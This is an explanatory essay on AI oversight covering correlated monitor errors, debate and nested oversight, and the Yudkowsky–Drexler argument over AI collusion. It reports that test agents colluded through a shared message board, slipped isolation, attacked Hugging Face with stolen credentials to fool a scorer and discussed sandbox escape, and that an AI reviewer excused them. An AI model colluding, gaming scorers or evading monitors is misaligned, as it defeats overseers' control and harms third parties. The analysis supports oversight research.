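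A faulty answer key distorts the results most for accurate models, because it accounts for a larger share of their apparent errors. Suppose two judges choose between two options, and 2% of the key is wrong. If the judges really err independently on 35% of questions, their measured errors will have a correlation of about 0.01, but if they err on only 6%, the correlation will be about 0.2. If 5% of the key is wrong, that alone could produce the correlation of 0.56 between judges that appear to be 92% accurate and whose real errors are independent.

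This could account for part of the trend in all three studies. It is less convincing for the safety dataset, where the three leading judges had an even higher correlation (0.60) but were only 71% accurate. About a quarter of the answer key would have to be wrong to explain that. Still, people can reasonably disagree about which of two responses is better, so some of these "errors" may be differences of opinion.

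Some pairs of models are also more independent than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models on ten tests, allowing for wrong answers that most models tend to choose. It measured how differently two models wrote by how much space a compression program saved when it compressed their responses together. Pairs that wrote most differently had about half as much excess shared failure as pairs that wrote most alike (0.086 compared with 0.167). The overall relationship was modest, and even the most different pairs failed together more often than expected by chance.

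Two models that make independent mistakes on one task may not do so on another. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude's and Gemini's deviations across 62 tasks were almost uncorrelated (0.12), while those of the other models had an average correlation of 0.90. But in Kohli's panel, a Claude model and a Gemini model were the most correlated pair, at 0.60. An organisation would have to measure how much the two models' mistakes overlap on the kind of cases it wants checked.

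These benchmarks also differ from monitoring. Recognising that a command would delete a live database may be easier than writing the right command, so a model that makes a mistake as an agent might notice it as a monitor. The benchmark results are a reason to test for shared blind spots, but they don't measure how often a monitor misses an agent's harmful actions.

### Shared models, training data and evidence

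Two checkers can make the same mistakes because they are the same model or closely related. In auto mode, a Claude model usually checks an agent that also runs on Claude. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same base model, changing only the random starting point. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. A buyer may not know that two products are related. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between a model from Google and one from the company Writer, but found that the two gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

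Unrelated models can learn the same mistakes from similar training data. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models from different makers on a sample of 300 writing systems. Their accuracy varied, but they overestimated and underestimated the same features. This is consistent with the models having absorbed the same slanted accounts, but doesn't prove it. Later training could also make models more alike, but when Hossain and colleagues tested one common method on three small models, it slightly reduced the correlation between their errors. The test was brief, and they do not claim to have identified the cause.

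Shared evidence can mislead even completely different checkers. If an income record is wrong, two unrelated AI systems and a human caseworker who all rely on it may refuse the same valid claim. Choosing another model will not help, but checking the claim against a payslip might. The child-welfare screeners in Pennsylvania could make this kind of check by looking up a family's records when the tool had calculated its score from faulty data. Similarly, the Caper system runs a command in a copy of the agent's environment before allowing it, which gives the monitor the command's effects as well as its text.

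Shared evidence is the easiest of the three causes to change, because many organisations can decide which records each monitor reads but few can retrain a leading model.

### Counting sources instead of votes

*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested this idea on simulated payments. An AI agent proposed to pay a supplier, and 12 monitors voted on whether to allow the payment. Four small open-weight models each served as three monitors, one given the invoice, one the company's own vendor record and one the supplier's online portal. Any one of these sources, if accurate, was enough to check the payment. The tests included deliberate attempts to get fraudulent payments approved and correct ones blocked.

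Monitors approved frauds almost only when the source they read was false. When it was, different models reading that source tended to fail together, while models reading the other two sources caught the fraud. Across all tests, how often two monitors failed together was closely related to whether they read the same source (a rank correlation of 0.70) and almost unrelated to whether they were the same model (0.01).

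Much more capable models had the same weakness in a further test that Zanolini had not planned in advance. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro each performed 1,020 checks. They gave identical verdicts in all of them, and were wrong exactly when their own source contained false details.

Mistaken objections to correct payments followed a different pattern. Some models were much easier to mislead than others, whichever source they read, so eight or more monitors across all three sources could make these mistakes.

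A simple count of votes is unreliable when monitors can share the same mistake. Suppose only 4 of 12 monitors approve a payment. The payment could be fraudulent, with all four having read the same false invoice. It could also be correct, with the four having read different sources and the other eight having objected wrongly. The count doesn't show whether the approvals rest on independent evidence.

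Zanolini therefore proposed approving a payment only if the monitors in favour had read at least two independent sources. This rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best vote-counting rule, which gave more weight to more accurate monitors. Both approved about 0.1% of frauds. An ordinary majority vote blocked 57% of correct payments. Zanolini pre-registered the comparison between the two-source rule and the best vote-counting rule, fixing the prediction and the standard for judging it before collecting the data.

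One of the four main pre-registered predictions failed. Zanolini had predicted that under any attack, enough monitors would remain correct for some rule to stop every fraud and allow every correct payment. In one case, the only monitors that still reliably approved correct payments had all read the invoice. A false invoice could have produced the same approvals for a fraud, so no rule could have distinguished such a fraud from a correct payment.

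Adding a rule engine solved this for the attacks in the study. The engine is a simple program that checks whether the payment details match the vendor record, and no wording can change the result. With the engine, the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments and the best vote-counting rule blocked 5.8%.

Accountants have long used the same principle when they match an invoice against a purchase order and a delivery receipt. Zanolini concedes that three rule engines could have done the whole job without AI if all three sources had been structured records. AI monitors are more useful for interpreting an email or judging whether a code change does what the customer asked, but the study did not test such judgments.

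The sources were also independent by design. In a real company, the vendor record and the portal might both take their data from the same place, and should then count as one source. The rule would also fail if two sources were false, and some decisions have only one source to check. Giving monitors different records will not reveal a misunderstanding they all share, such as a misreading of the company's refund policy.

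### Whether people are more independent

People share errors too, because they learn from the same teachers and find the same cases confusing. Kohli made a rough comparison using sentence pairs that 100 people had already labelled. A panel of ten people was equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine AI models. These figures imply an average correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16 between people's errors, and 0.33 to 0.39 between the models'.

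The comparison probably favors people. The answer key was the majority opinion of those 100 people, so a mistake that most of them made counted as correct, and an AI that avoided it was marked wrong. Kohli also estimated the human figure by drawing labels at random from the pool, without tracking each person across questions. This method accounts for some questions being hard for everyone, but not for habits that particular people share.

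People can also make the same mistakes as the machine. Goel and colleagues cite earlier research in which image-recognition models trained on more data made mistakes more like people's. In Anthropic's permission study, the testers caught an even smaller share of the dangerous commands that auto mode had missed than of all dangerous commands. Reviewers who see the AI's verdict before forming their own can also be influenced by it. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions might have made different mistakes, or none, if they had read the mammograms first.

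An independent reviewer may add less than a correlated one who misses fewer errors. Suppose an AI monitor misses 10% of errors. Adding a similar AI with the same miss rate, and a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, would reduce the share of errors that get through to 5.5%. Adding a person who misses 60%, about the share of silent defects that participants missed in the coding experiment, would reduce it only to 6%, even if the person's misses were independent of the monitor's. A careful person who misses 20% would reduce it to 2% if their misses were also independent.

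When the two miss rates differ, the formula for joint misses becomes

m₁m₂ + r√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

With a correlation of 0.2, the careful person and the monitor would together miss 4.4% of errors. This is still better than using the second AI, but the person would lose more than half of the advantage that came from being more independent than that AI.

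## Overseeing a more capable system, and the possibility of collusion

The fifth premise of the argument for AI oversight is that an AI monitor can judge the system it watches and will report its findings truthfully. Both become less certain as the overseen system becomes more capable. A weak monitor may not understand what it is checking, and one capable enough to understand may also be able to help the other system deceive people.

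### When checking is easier than producing

The hope that a weaker overseer can judge a stronger system depends on checking work being easier than producing it. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but confirming that 83 and 97 work takes only one multiplication.

A proof in a formal system is a much stronger case. Each step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed list of rules. A mathematician may need years to find the proof, but a fairly simple computer program can check every step. The check works even if the author is more capable than the program or is dishonest, because no wording can make an invalid step valid. People still have to make sure that the formal statement of the theorem matches what they meant.

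A long plan with delayed effects can be almost as hard to check as to write. Suppose an AI system proposes how a country should rebuild its electricity grid over 15 years. An overseer can check the arithmetic and whether the plan breaks any laws, but whether the plan is good depends on future prices, new technology and how people respond. The overseer would have to predict all this, which is most of what made the plan hard to write. The results would eventually show whether the plan was good, but only after the country had spent the money. And if training has rewarded the system for plans that overseers approve, it may have become better at writing plans that look good, whether or not they are.

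Most work that people want checked falls between these two cases. For example, a single input that produces a wrong answer proves that a computer program has an error, and a reviewer can confirm it quickly. There is usually no comparably short proof that a program has no errors. An overseer's job is therefore much easier when someone else points out the error, and AI systems could do this.

### Critique and debate

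In critique, one AI system looks for flaws in another's work, and a judge (a person or a weaker AI) decides whether the flaws are real. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and the judge picks a winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes debate as one of several methods that use competition to bring out information a weaker judge might otherwise miss.

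Suppose one AI claims that a million payments add up to a certain total, another AI disagrees, and the judge has time to look up only one payment. The first AI must give a subtotal for each half of the list. If the total is wrong, either a subtotal is also wrong or the two don't add up to the total. The second AI picks the half it disputes, and the first AI divides that half again. After 20 rounds, they disagree about a single payment, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, and the judge looks up that payment. The judge does only 20 small additions and one lookup, but will catch a false total as long as the second AI can always identify a wrong subtotal.

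A long argument can contain a mistake that neither debater can find, even when the honest one has good reason to think the conclusion is false. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* cites mathematical work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who in 2024 proved guarantees for one form of debate and in 2025 analysed when such methods remain sound despite obfuscated arguments. Such guarantees apply to a real dispute only if it meets the theorem's assumptions.

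Critique can also mislead the judge. If developers reward a critic for persuading the judge that there is a flaw, the critic may learn to invent convincing flaws. The judge would then miss fewer errors but reject more good work.

### How oversight fares as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how an overseer's chances change as the system it watches becomes more capable. They treated oversight as a game between a "Guard", the overseer, and a "Houdini", which tries to defeat it. After playing many models against one another, they gave each model two Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, one for each role. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

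1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

With equal ratings the chance is 50%. A Guard rated 400 points lower wins about one game in 11.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. By the same formula, a gap of 400 points means that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in 11. The researchers expected skill in each role to stay flat until a model could play at all, then rise steadily with general ability, and level off once the model played as well as possible.

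They used four games and estimated how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini were 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out in a group discussion which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two debaters argue opposite sides | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden on purpose in a program | 10.0% |
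| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its developer's control | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is much less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. Encouragingly, more capable judges did better on the main set of questions, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. On another set, the capability of the judges and debaters made little difference.

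In the code game, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. More capable attackers were more likely to produce a flaw that worked and still passed the program's ordinary tests, but they were no better at hiding their flaws. Even the strongest attackers won little more than half of their games against the weakest overseers, so the 10% estimate appears to come from extending the fitted lines well beyond those results.

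All four percentages are projections of this kind. The models were also playing roles the researchers had assigned, and they are now several generations old. Engels and colleagues point out that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping, and that people would often find the hidden flaws in the code obvious. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often a current monitor would fail. The more useful finding is that the effect of a capability gap depends heavily on the task, so an organisation can't assume that a monitor that succeeds at one kind of checking will succeed at another.

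*No One Monitor Fits All* (2026) similarly found that no monitoring strategy was best for every model. It tested five models as monitors of AI agents, using five strategies on two types of task. The strategies included judging the agent's actions directly, questioning the agent, and having AI systems debate its behaviour. GPT-5 did well by judging directly, while the older GPT-4o improved greatly with "blind" debate, in which the judge reads the debaters' arguments but not the record of what the agent did.

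The study measured performance by AUC, the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. Blind debate raised GPT-4o's score by 0.31. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, gained less, whichever strategy it used. This weakens the case for using a clever procedure to make up for a weak monitor, since the weakest monitors need the most help.

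A developer could respond by using a more capable monitor, perhaps a copy of the overseen system. That narrows the gap in ability but makes dishonesty a greater concern. People may trust a weak model because it seems incapable of sophisticated deception, but they can't trust a strong one for that reason. Debate has the same problem because, as Engels and colleagues note, it assumes that the debaters really oppose each other, but advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge.

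### Yudkowsky and Drexler on collusion

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, published a list of reasons for this view in 2022. Two of them concern plans to restrain AI systems by setting them against one another. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) summarises his claim that having many equally capable systems with different goals would not protect people, because the systems could cooperate well enough to act as one. They might respect checks and balances among themselves and still treat people as an unchecked government would.

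In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that secretly wants to fill the universe with paperclips checks designs made by an AI that secretly wants to fill it with staples. The designer can commit to sharing the universe equally if the checker lets a harmful design through. The two have no goal in common, but each would rather have half the universe than leave people in charge of all of it. Each could trust the other because a sufficiently intelligent system could examine how the other reasons and confirm that it will keep the bargain. People could not join such a bargain because they can't examine the systems that closely.

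Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued later in 2022 that collusion depends on conditions that designers can prevent. According to his *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, collusion becomes harder as the systems' abilities, knowledge, situations and roles become more diverse and adversarial, and adding more systems can make it harder still. His examples of such roles include auditors, competitors and teams that look for weaknesses. Drexler stresses that his argument assumes no limit on the systems' intelligence.

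Drexler also complained that worries about collusion had led people to dismiss promising methods without stating their assumptions. He wrote that they would need something like a theorem to rule out a whole approach. Yudkowsky did not claim to have one. He accepted that relatively weak AI systems might fail to cooperate, but asked what such systems could do to prevent a disaster once other people built stronger ones. Drexler answered that they could help build defences in advance by doing well-defined work in engineering, planning and testing.

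The two therefore disagree about whether systems far more intelligent than people would collude, and about whether weaker systems could do enough to matter. Neither position rules out using an AI to monitor today's coding agents. But Yudkowsky's argument is a reason not to assume that a monitor that works today will keep working as it and the system it oversees become more capable.

### What collusion would require

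Collusion seems to require goals that both systems can advance together, a way to coordinate, some memory of what they have agreed, and an expected gain. Drexler's position is stronger on some of these conditions than on others.

AI systems with different goals can still collude. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes the hope that AI systems misaligned with people will also be misaligned with each other, so that developers can reward each for betraying the other. It argues that such systems could ally against people instead. Two parties with different goals can usually find a bargain that suits both. One side's gain must be the other's loss only when their interests are exactly opposed. Rewarding a monitor for catching an agent's mistakes makes their interests opposed on that task. But nobody knows how to train two systems whose goals are exactly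 opposed in everything, and Yudkowsky considers this far beyond current methods.

Two systems normally need a communication channel to coordinate. Developers can run them separately, restrict what each one reads, and limit a monitor's output to a verdict and a short reason. Drexler also suggested denying them a shared clock so that they cannot time their actions together. These measures would stop ordinary messages but would be less effective against systems that could coordinate by predicting each other, as Yudkowsky expects very intelligent ones to do. Two copies of one model may already manage a crude version of this, because they tend to respond to the same situation in the same way.

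A monitor that starts each case with no memory cannot return a favour or learn which agents keep their promises. It also cannot tell from experience whether an offer to collude is real. Developers can save a copy of the monitor and test it offline as often as they like, with a different fake offer each time. Drexler argued that repeated probing of this kind, perhaps by highly intelligent AI systems, could make some deceptions unwise. The method works only if the monitor cannot tell the fake offers from real ones.

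Finally, a monitor that weighs its options will collude only if it expects to gain. Let s be the chance that the scheme succeeds, G the gain if it does, L the loss if someone exposes it and R the reward for reporting it. Colluding is worthwhile when

sG − (1 − s)L > R

Suppose that 20 monitors watch the same agent and a scheme works only if all of them stay silent. If each of the other 19 has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that they all stay silent (s) is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. Suppose also that a monitor gains 10 if the scheme works (G), loses 5 if it stays silent and another monitor reports the scheme (L), and gains 1 for reporting it (R). A monitor that stays silent can then expect to lose about 3, so it should report the scheme. But if the 20 monitors are copies that always make the same choice, s is 1 whenever one of them stays silent, and collusion is worth 10.

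This arithmetic is why Drexler prefers diverse systems. Yudkowsky disagrees because he expects very intelligent monitors to predict one another well enough to behave like the copies, whatever their design. The possible gain from collusion might also be enormous, and a developer can't offer a monitor anything worth as much as half the universe. In the example, collusion becomes worthwhile even for independent monitors once G is above about 40.

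### Agents that cooperated without permission

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI agents may cooperate without making any calculation like this. In July, while testing its models on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened next. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident.

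About 1,200 of the agents found that they could leave messages for one another through a service they all used to install software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for clues about how the test was scored.

The agents had most of what collusion requires. Their tasks differed, but they had a common interest: many had unintentionally been given tasks that could not be solved as instructed, and all were looking for a way to fool the scorer. They could communicate through a message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them from communicating. The board also served as a shared memory. The agent that started it passed its research to a newer agent with the same task, which then assigned work to hundreds of others.

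Expected gain explains less of their behaviour. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Recruiting agents looked for those with little budget left and sometimes pressed them hard. Many volunteers thought they had less to lose because they wrongly believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway. But METR also found a general inclination to help "peers". One researcher noted that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this inclination, but the investigators did not have a chance to check.

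Of 533 agents that had been on the board for some time when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. At least one refused, writing in its reasoning that the attack was malicious and that it should stay away.

The incident supports Yudkowsky's view in one respect, since isolation is clearly harder to achieve than it sounds. It leaves Drexler's view largely untested, because nobody had asked these agents to watch one another or offered them a reward for exposing the others. The agents were not diverse either. One internal OpenAI model accounted for about 95% of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol for most or all of the rest. Cooperation is easiest among near-identical agents with the same problem. These agents' motives were also much narrower than those in Yudkowsky's example. When agents wrote about falsifying records, they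 were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people.

In September, Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reported another case. Agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had posted 18,000 messages on a German website over six weeks, sharing test answers and discussing how to get out of their restricted environments. They used 3,700 names, but they chose the names themselves, so the number of agents is uncertain.

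### An AI reviewer that made excuses for the agents

METR's investigation of the July incident bears more directly on AI oversight. The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. They found that the model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading.

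In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made the change look harmless. The AI reviewer's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reviewer to look at the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, because the agent had approval from the other agents on the message board.

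METR saw no sign that either reviewer was lying. The reviewers may have accepted the explanations in the text they were reading, as a human reader can sympathise with a story's narrator. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken a small part in the attack, so a shared way of judging such situations could also be responsible. But the investigators admitted that they could not rule out deliberate deception and might not have detected it.

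A sympathetic monitor and a colluding one could produce the same misleading report, so the incident is evidence that a monitor can favour the system it watches, but not that the two were working together. The remedies differ because clearer instructions might correct a sympathetic monitor, while a colluding one could follow them and still leave out what mattered. The investigators got somewhat better results by changing their instructions.

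### Reading an agent's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it for signs of trouble. This reasoning helped the investigators greatly in the Hugging Face case, because agents openly discussed cheating and acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds. Although many of them aimed to falsify the record of their actions, they made little effort to disguise their reasoning. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring it was likely to work. It also found that the monitoring systems companies actually used caught many harmful actions but varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled.

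An agent's reasoning can also mislead the judges that read it, as it sometimes did in *No One Monitor Fits All* on tasks where the agent had cheated to get a high score. This supports Anthropic's decision to withhold such explanations from auto mode. A safer arrangement might be to use the agent's reasoning to raise suspicion but never to dismiss it. The monitor should treat an agent's statement that it is about to break a rule as true, but should look for other evidence when the agent writes that the user would approve.

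This evidence may be getting harder to use. METR found passages of reasoning difficult to interpret without a lot of context. In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one reader thought agents' reasoning was becoming less legible but still reasonably clear. Another worried that no single agent's record would show that a group was coordinating, and that the AI systems summarising those records for human staff might describe the group too favourably.

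Developers can also spoil this evidence by accident. If they reward a model for completing tasks and penalise it whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, it may learn to cheat without mentioning it. OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their written reasoning, which may be one reason its agents wrote so freely.

### Who oversees the overseer

If people can't trust the overseen system without a monitor, they may need another monitor to check the first, and so on without end. The Hugging Face investigation ran into this problem when its AI reviewers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which people could only partly check. METR concluded that without AI the work would have been completely infeasible in the time available, even though the reviewers were often unreliable.

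One proposal is for people to use a weak model they trust to oversee a slightly stronger one. Once they are satisfied with the stronger model, they use it to oversee the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight and calculated when it helps. Every step must succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose the final system is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, and the task favours overseers by 400 points when the two sides are equally capable. If skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability, their formula gives these results:

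| Number of steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps are much better than one, but they still fail two times in three. With more steps, each one is safer but there are more chances to fail. If the task doesn't favour overseers at all, one step succeeds about 1% of the time and two steps do slightly worse, so adding steps doesn't help. The calculation treats the steps as independent, but in practice a model that wrongly passed its check would then oversee the next model.

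A different reply to the regress is that the overseer can be easier to check than the system it oversees. A coding agent can take an almost unlimited variety of actions over hours or days, and each action changes the situation for the next. A monitor can have a much narrower job, such as reading one proposed action and answering yes or no. It doesn't need internet access, memory between cases or the ability to take actions itself. Developers can test a fixed version on cases with known answers and repeat any case as often as they like.

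This allows more testing than would be practical with a person. If a monitor catches all of 300 planted errors, its miss rate for errors of that kind is probably below 1%, by the calculation used earlier for 100 correct outputs in a row. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, developers would need to plant about 3,000 errors and the monitor would have to catch them all. A human reviewer would take weeks to check 3,000 cases, and the way they review might change during the test. A monitor could finish in hours.

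A monitor with a narrow output can still depend on complex judgment. To decide whether a change to a program is safe, it may need to understand the program as well as the agent does, and it may then be as hard to predict as the agent. Tests of the monitor also cover only the kinds of error that their designers thought of, and the results carry over to real use only if the monitor behaves the same way in both. Developers can check this partly by making planted cases look like real ones, but this gets harder as monitors get better at recognising tests.

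The reply is strongest where checking is easiest. A program that checks formal proofs ends the regress almost completely, because it is simple enough for people to inspect and can neither misunderstand its task nor collude. A monitor that decides whether a payment matches an invoice is a little further from that ideal, and one that judges a 15-year plan for an electricity grid is much further.

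## Dividing the work between AI monitors and human reviewers

An AI monitor with a narrow job still makes mistakes, so organisations usually keep some human review. The monitor then determines which cases people see, and this can recreate the conditions that make people poor reviewers.

### One million actions

Suppose a company's AI agents take one million actions, 100 of them dangerous, and a monitor checks them all. The monitor wrongly flags 0.4% of safe actions and misses 17% of dangerous ones, the error rates Anthropic reported for auto mode in March 2026.

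| | Monitor flags it | Monitor lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous action | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Harmless action | about 4,000 | about 995,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | about 4,080 | about 995,920 | 1,000,000 |

About 2% of the actions the monitor flags are dangerous (83 of about 4,080), compared with 0.01% of all actions (one in 10,000). At a minute each, a person could review the flagged actions in 68 hours, while reviewing every action would take almost 17,000 hours.

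That greatly reduces the reviewers' work, but 49 of every 50 flags are false alarms. A reviewer who learns this will expect the next flag to be harmless, and in search experiments where about 2% of displays contained a target, people missed many of the targets. The task may also be harder than before, because the harmless actions in the queue are the ones that resembled dangerous actions enough for the monitor to flag them.

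If the monitor blocks flagged actions until a person releases them, human review can let more dangerous actions through. Suppose reviewers wrongly release 30% of the dangerous actions they see, which is the share of targets that volunteers missed when only one display in 100 contained a tool. About 25 of the 83 dangerous actions that the monitor flagged would then go ahead, along with the 17 it missed, for a total of 42 instead of 17. In return, the reviewers would release harmless actions that the monitor had wrongly stopped.

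Computer security specialists met this problem decades ago with programs that watch networks for break-ins. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such programs. In the example, catching all 100 dangerous actions would raise the share of justified flags only from 2.0% to 2.4%. For half of the flags to be justified, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, roughly a fiftieth of the present rate. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting on every alarm is costly but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

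The actions the monitor let through include 17 dangerous ones, or about 1 in 58,600. Someone who audits them is again reviewing decisions that are almost all correct, and errors are nearly six times rarer than before the company had a monitor. An auditor who spent a minute on each action would need about 24 weeks of full-time work, on average, to come across one dangerous action, and might not recognise it.

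The results depend heavily on the assumed figure of 100 dangerous actions. With these error rates, a flag multiplies the odds that an action is dangerous by about 208 (0.83/0.004), and the absence of a flag divides them by about 5.9 (0.996/0.17).

| Assumed prevalence | Flags per million actions | Share of flags that are justified | Dangerous actions missed | Prevalence among unflagged actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
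| 1 in 100,000 | 4,010 | 0.2% | 1.7 | 1 in 586,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,080 | 2% | 17 | 1 in 58,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,830 | 17% | 170 | 1 in 5,850 |
| 1 in 100 | 12,260 | 68% | 1,700 | 1 in 581 |

If one action in 100 is dangerous, two-thirds of the flags are justified, so false alarms are no longer the reviewer's main problem. But the monitor misses 1,700 dangerous actions, which few organisations would accept. As the agents improve, dangerous actions become rarer and the company moves up the table. Fewer dangerous actions get through, but false alarms make up more of the reviewer's queue.

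When auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent to find another approach, and it involves the user only after repeated blocks. This keeps most flags out of the human review queue, but it means that people seldom check whether the blocks were justified. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a block, and calls this evidence that the monitor is doing real work. However, at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would cause a block in about 10% of sessions if a typical session had about 26 actions.

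### Escalating uncertain cases

A monitor can escalate the cases it is unsure about, instead of every case it considers bad. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind with an AI system that searched the web to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. They ran the system 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They measured the system's confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed.

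The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human verdict for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. It reached 91.3% when the raters could also see the search results and quotations the AI had found.

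This design gives people cases where they can help, and errors remain common among those cases. The AI's verdict was wrong on about 40% of the escalated sentences, so reviewers had little reason to assume it was right.

This approach misses errors that the AI makes confidently. The figures imply that the AI got about 236 sentences wrong and that about 125 of these were above the confidence cutoff, so even perfect reviewers would have left more than half of its errors in place. Jain and colleagues also chose the cutoff from among those that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

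### Judging before seeing the machine's verdict

Reviewers' accuracy also depends on what they see alongside an escalated case. In another part of the study, Jain and colleagues gave different groups of raters different parts of the AI's output. On the low-confidence sentences, individual raters were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% with the search results and quotations. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did much better when the AI was right but worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, and had no clear gain overall. Shah and colleagues had warned that people "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to it.

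The benefit of showing only the evidence did not last. When the researchers returned to the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, probably through practice. Evidence alone no longer helped on the low-confidence sentences, and adding the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. An organisation would need to repeat such tests as its reviewers gain experience.

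A stricter approach has people reach their own verdict before they see the AI's output. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

Reading independently prevents the AI's verdict from influencing the first human verdict, but two people still have to do the whole task. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the same trial found that one radiologist and the AI detected about as many cancers as two radiologists, so an independent AI reader could also save work. The remaining radiologist would still see cancers just as rarely.

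Someone must also decide what to do when the person and the AI disagree, because people can give too little weight to an accurate AI's answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which doctors scored 76% on written diagnostic cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%.

### Auditing what the monitor let through

Reviewers who see only escalated actions will miss any dangerous action that the monitor confidently approved. A random audit of unflagged actions can find these mistakes, but the auditor has to read a very large number of actions. If an auditor carefully examines 3,000 unflagged actions from the example and finds nothing wrong, the rate of dangerous actions among all unflagged actions is probably below 1 in 1,000. But the example assumed a rate of 1 in 10,000 before any monitoring, so this audit could not distinguish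 a good monitor from one that approved everything.

Auditors can find more misses by reviewing the actions where misses are more likely. In auto mode, a strict first stage flags many actions and a second stage releases most of them. By the published error rates, about 10 of the 17 missed dangerous actions would be among those released, or 1 in every 7,800 released actions. The other 7 would be among the actions the first stage approved, or about 1 in every 139,000. An hour spent reviewing released actions would uncover about 18 times as many misses as an hour spent on those the first stage approved.

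Even among the released actions, dangerous ones would be only slightly more common than in the original million. Auditors who checked only released actions would also never see the dangerous actions that raised no suspicion, so some of the sample should still be random.

### Reviewing plans and limiting damage

People can also review an agent's plan before it starts work and leave the individual steps to the monitor. They then make fewer, more substantial decisions, and Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single requests. A plan that names the branches an agent will delete could keep the monitor from mistaking a user's vague request for consent.

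A sound plan does not guarantee safe steps. "Rebuild the program" may be reasonable in a plan, but the command that carries it out could delete the source code. Agents also change course when something fails. If they need approval for every small change, the user is back to approving a stream of requests. Without that approval, they may do something the user never considered.

Another approach is to make misses less harmful. If people noticed and reversed nine in ten of the 17 missed actions before those actions did any damage, about two would cause lasting harm, the same as if the monitor's miss rate fell from 17% to about 2%. Auto mode already relies on reversal for edits to project files.

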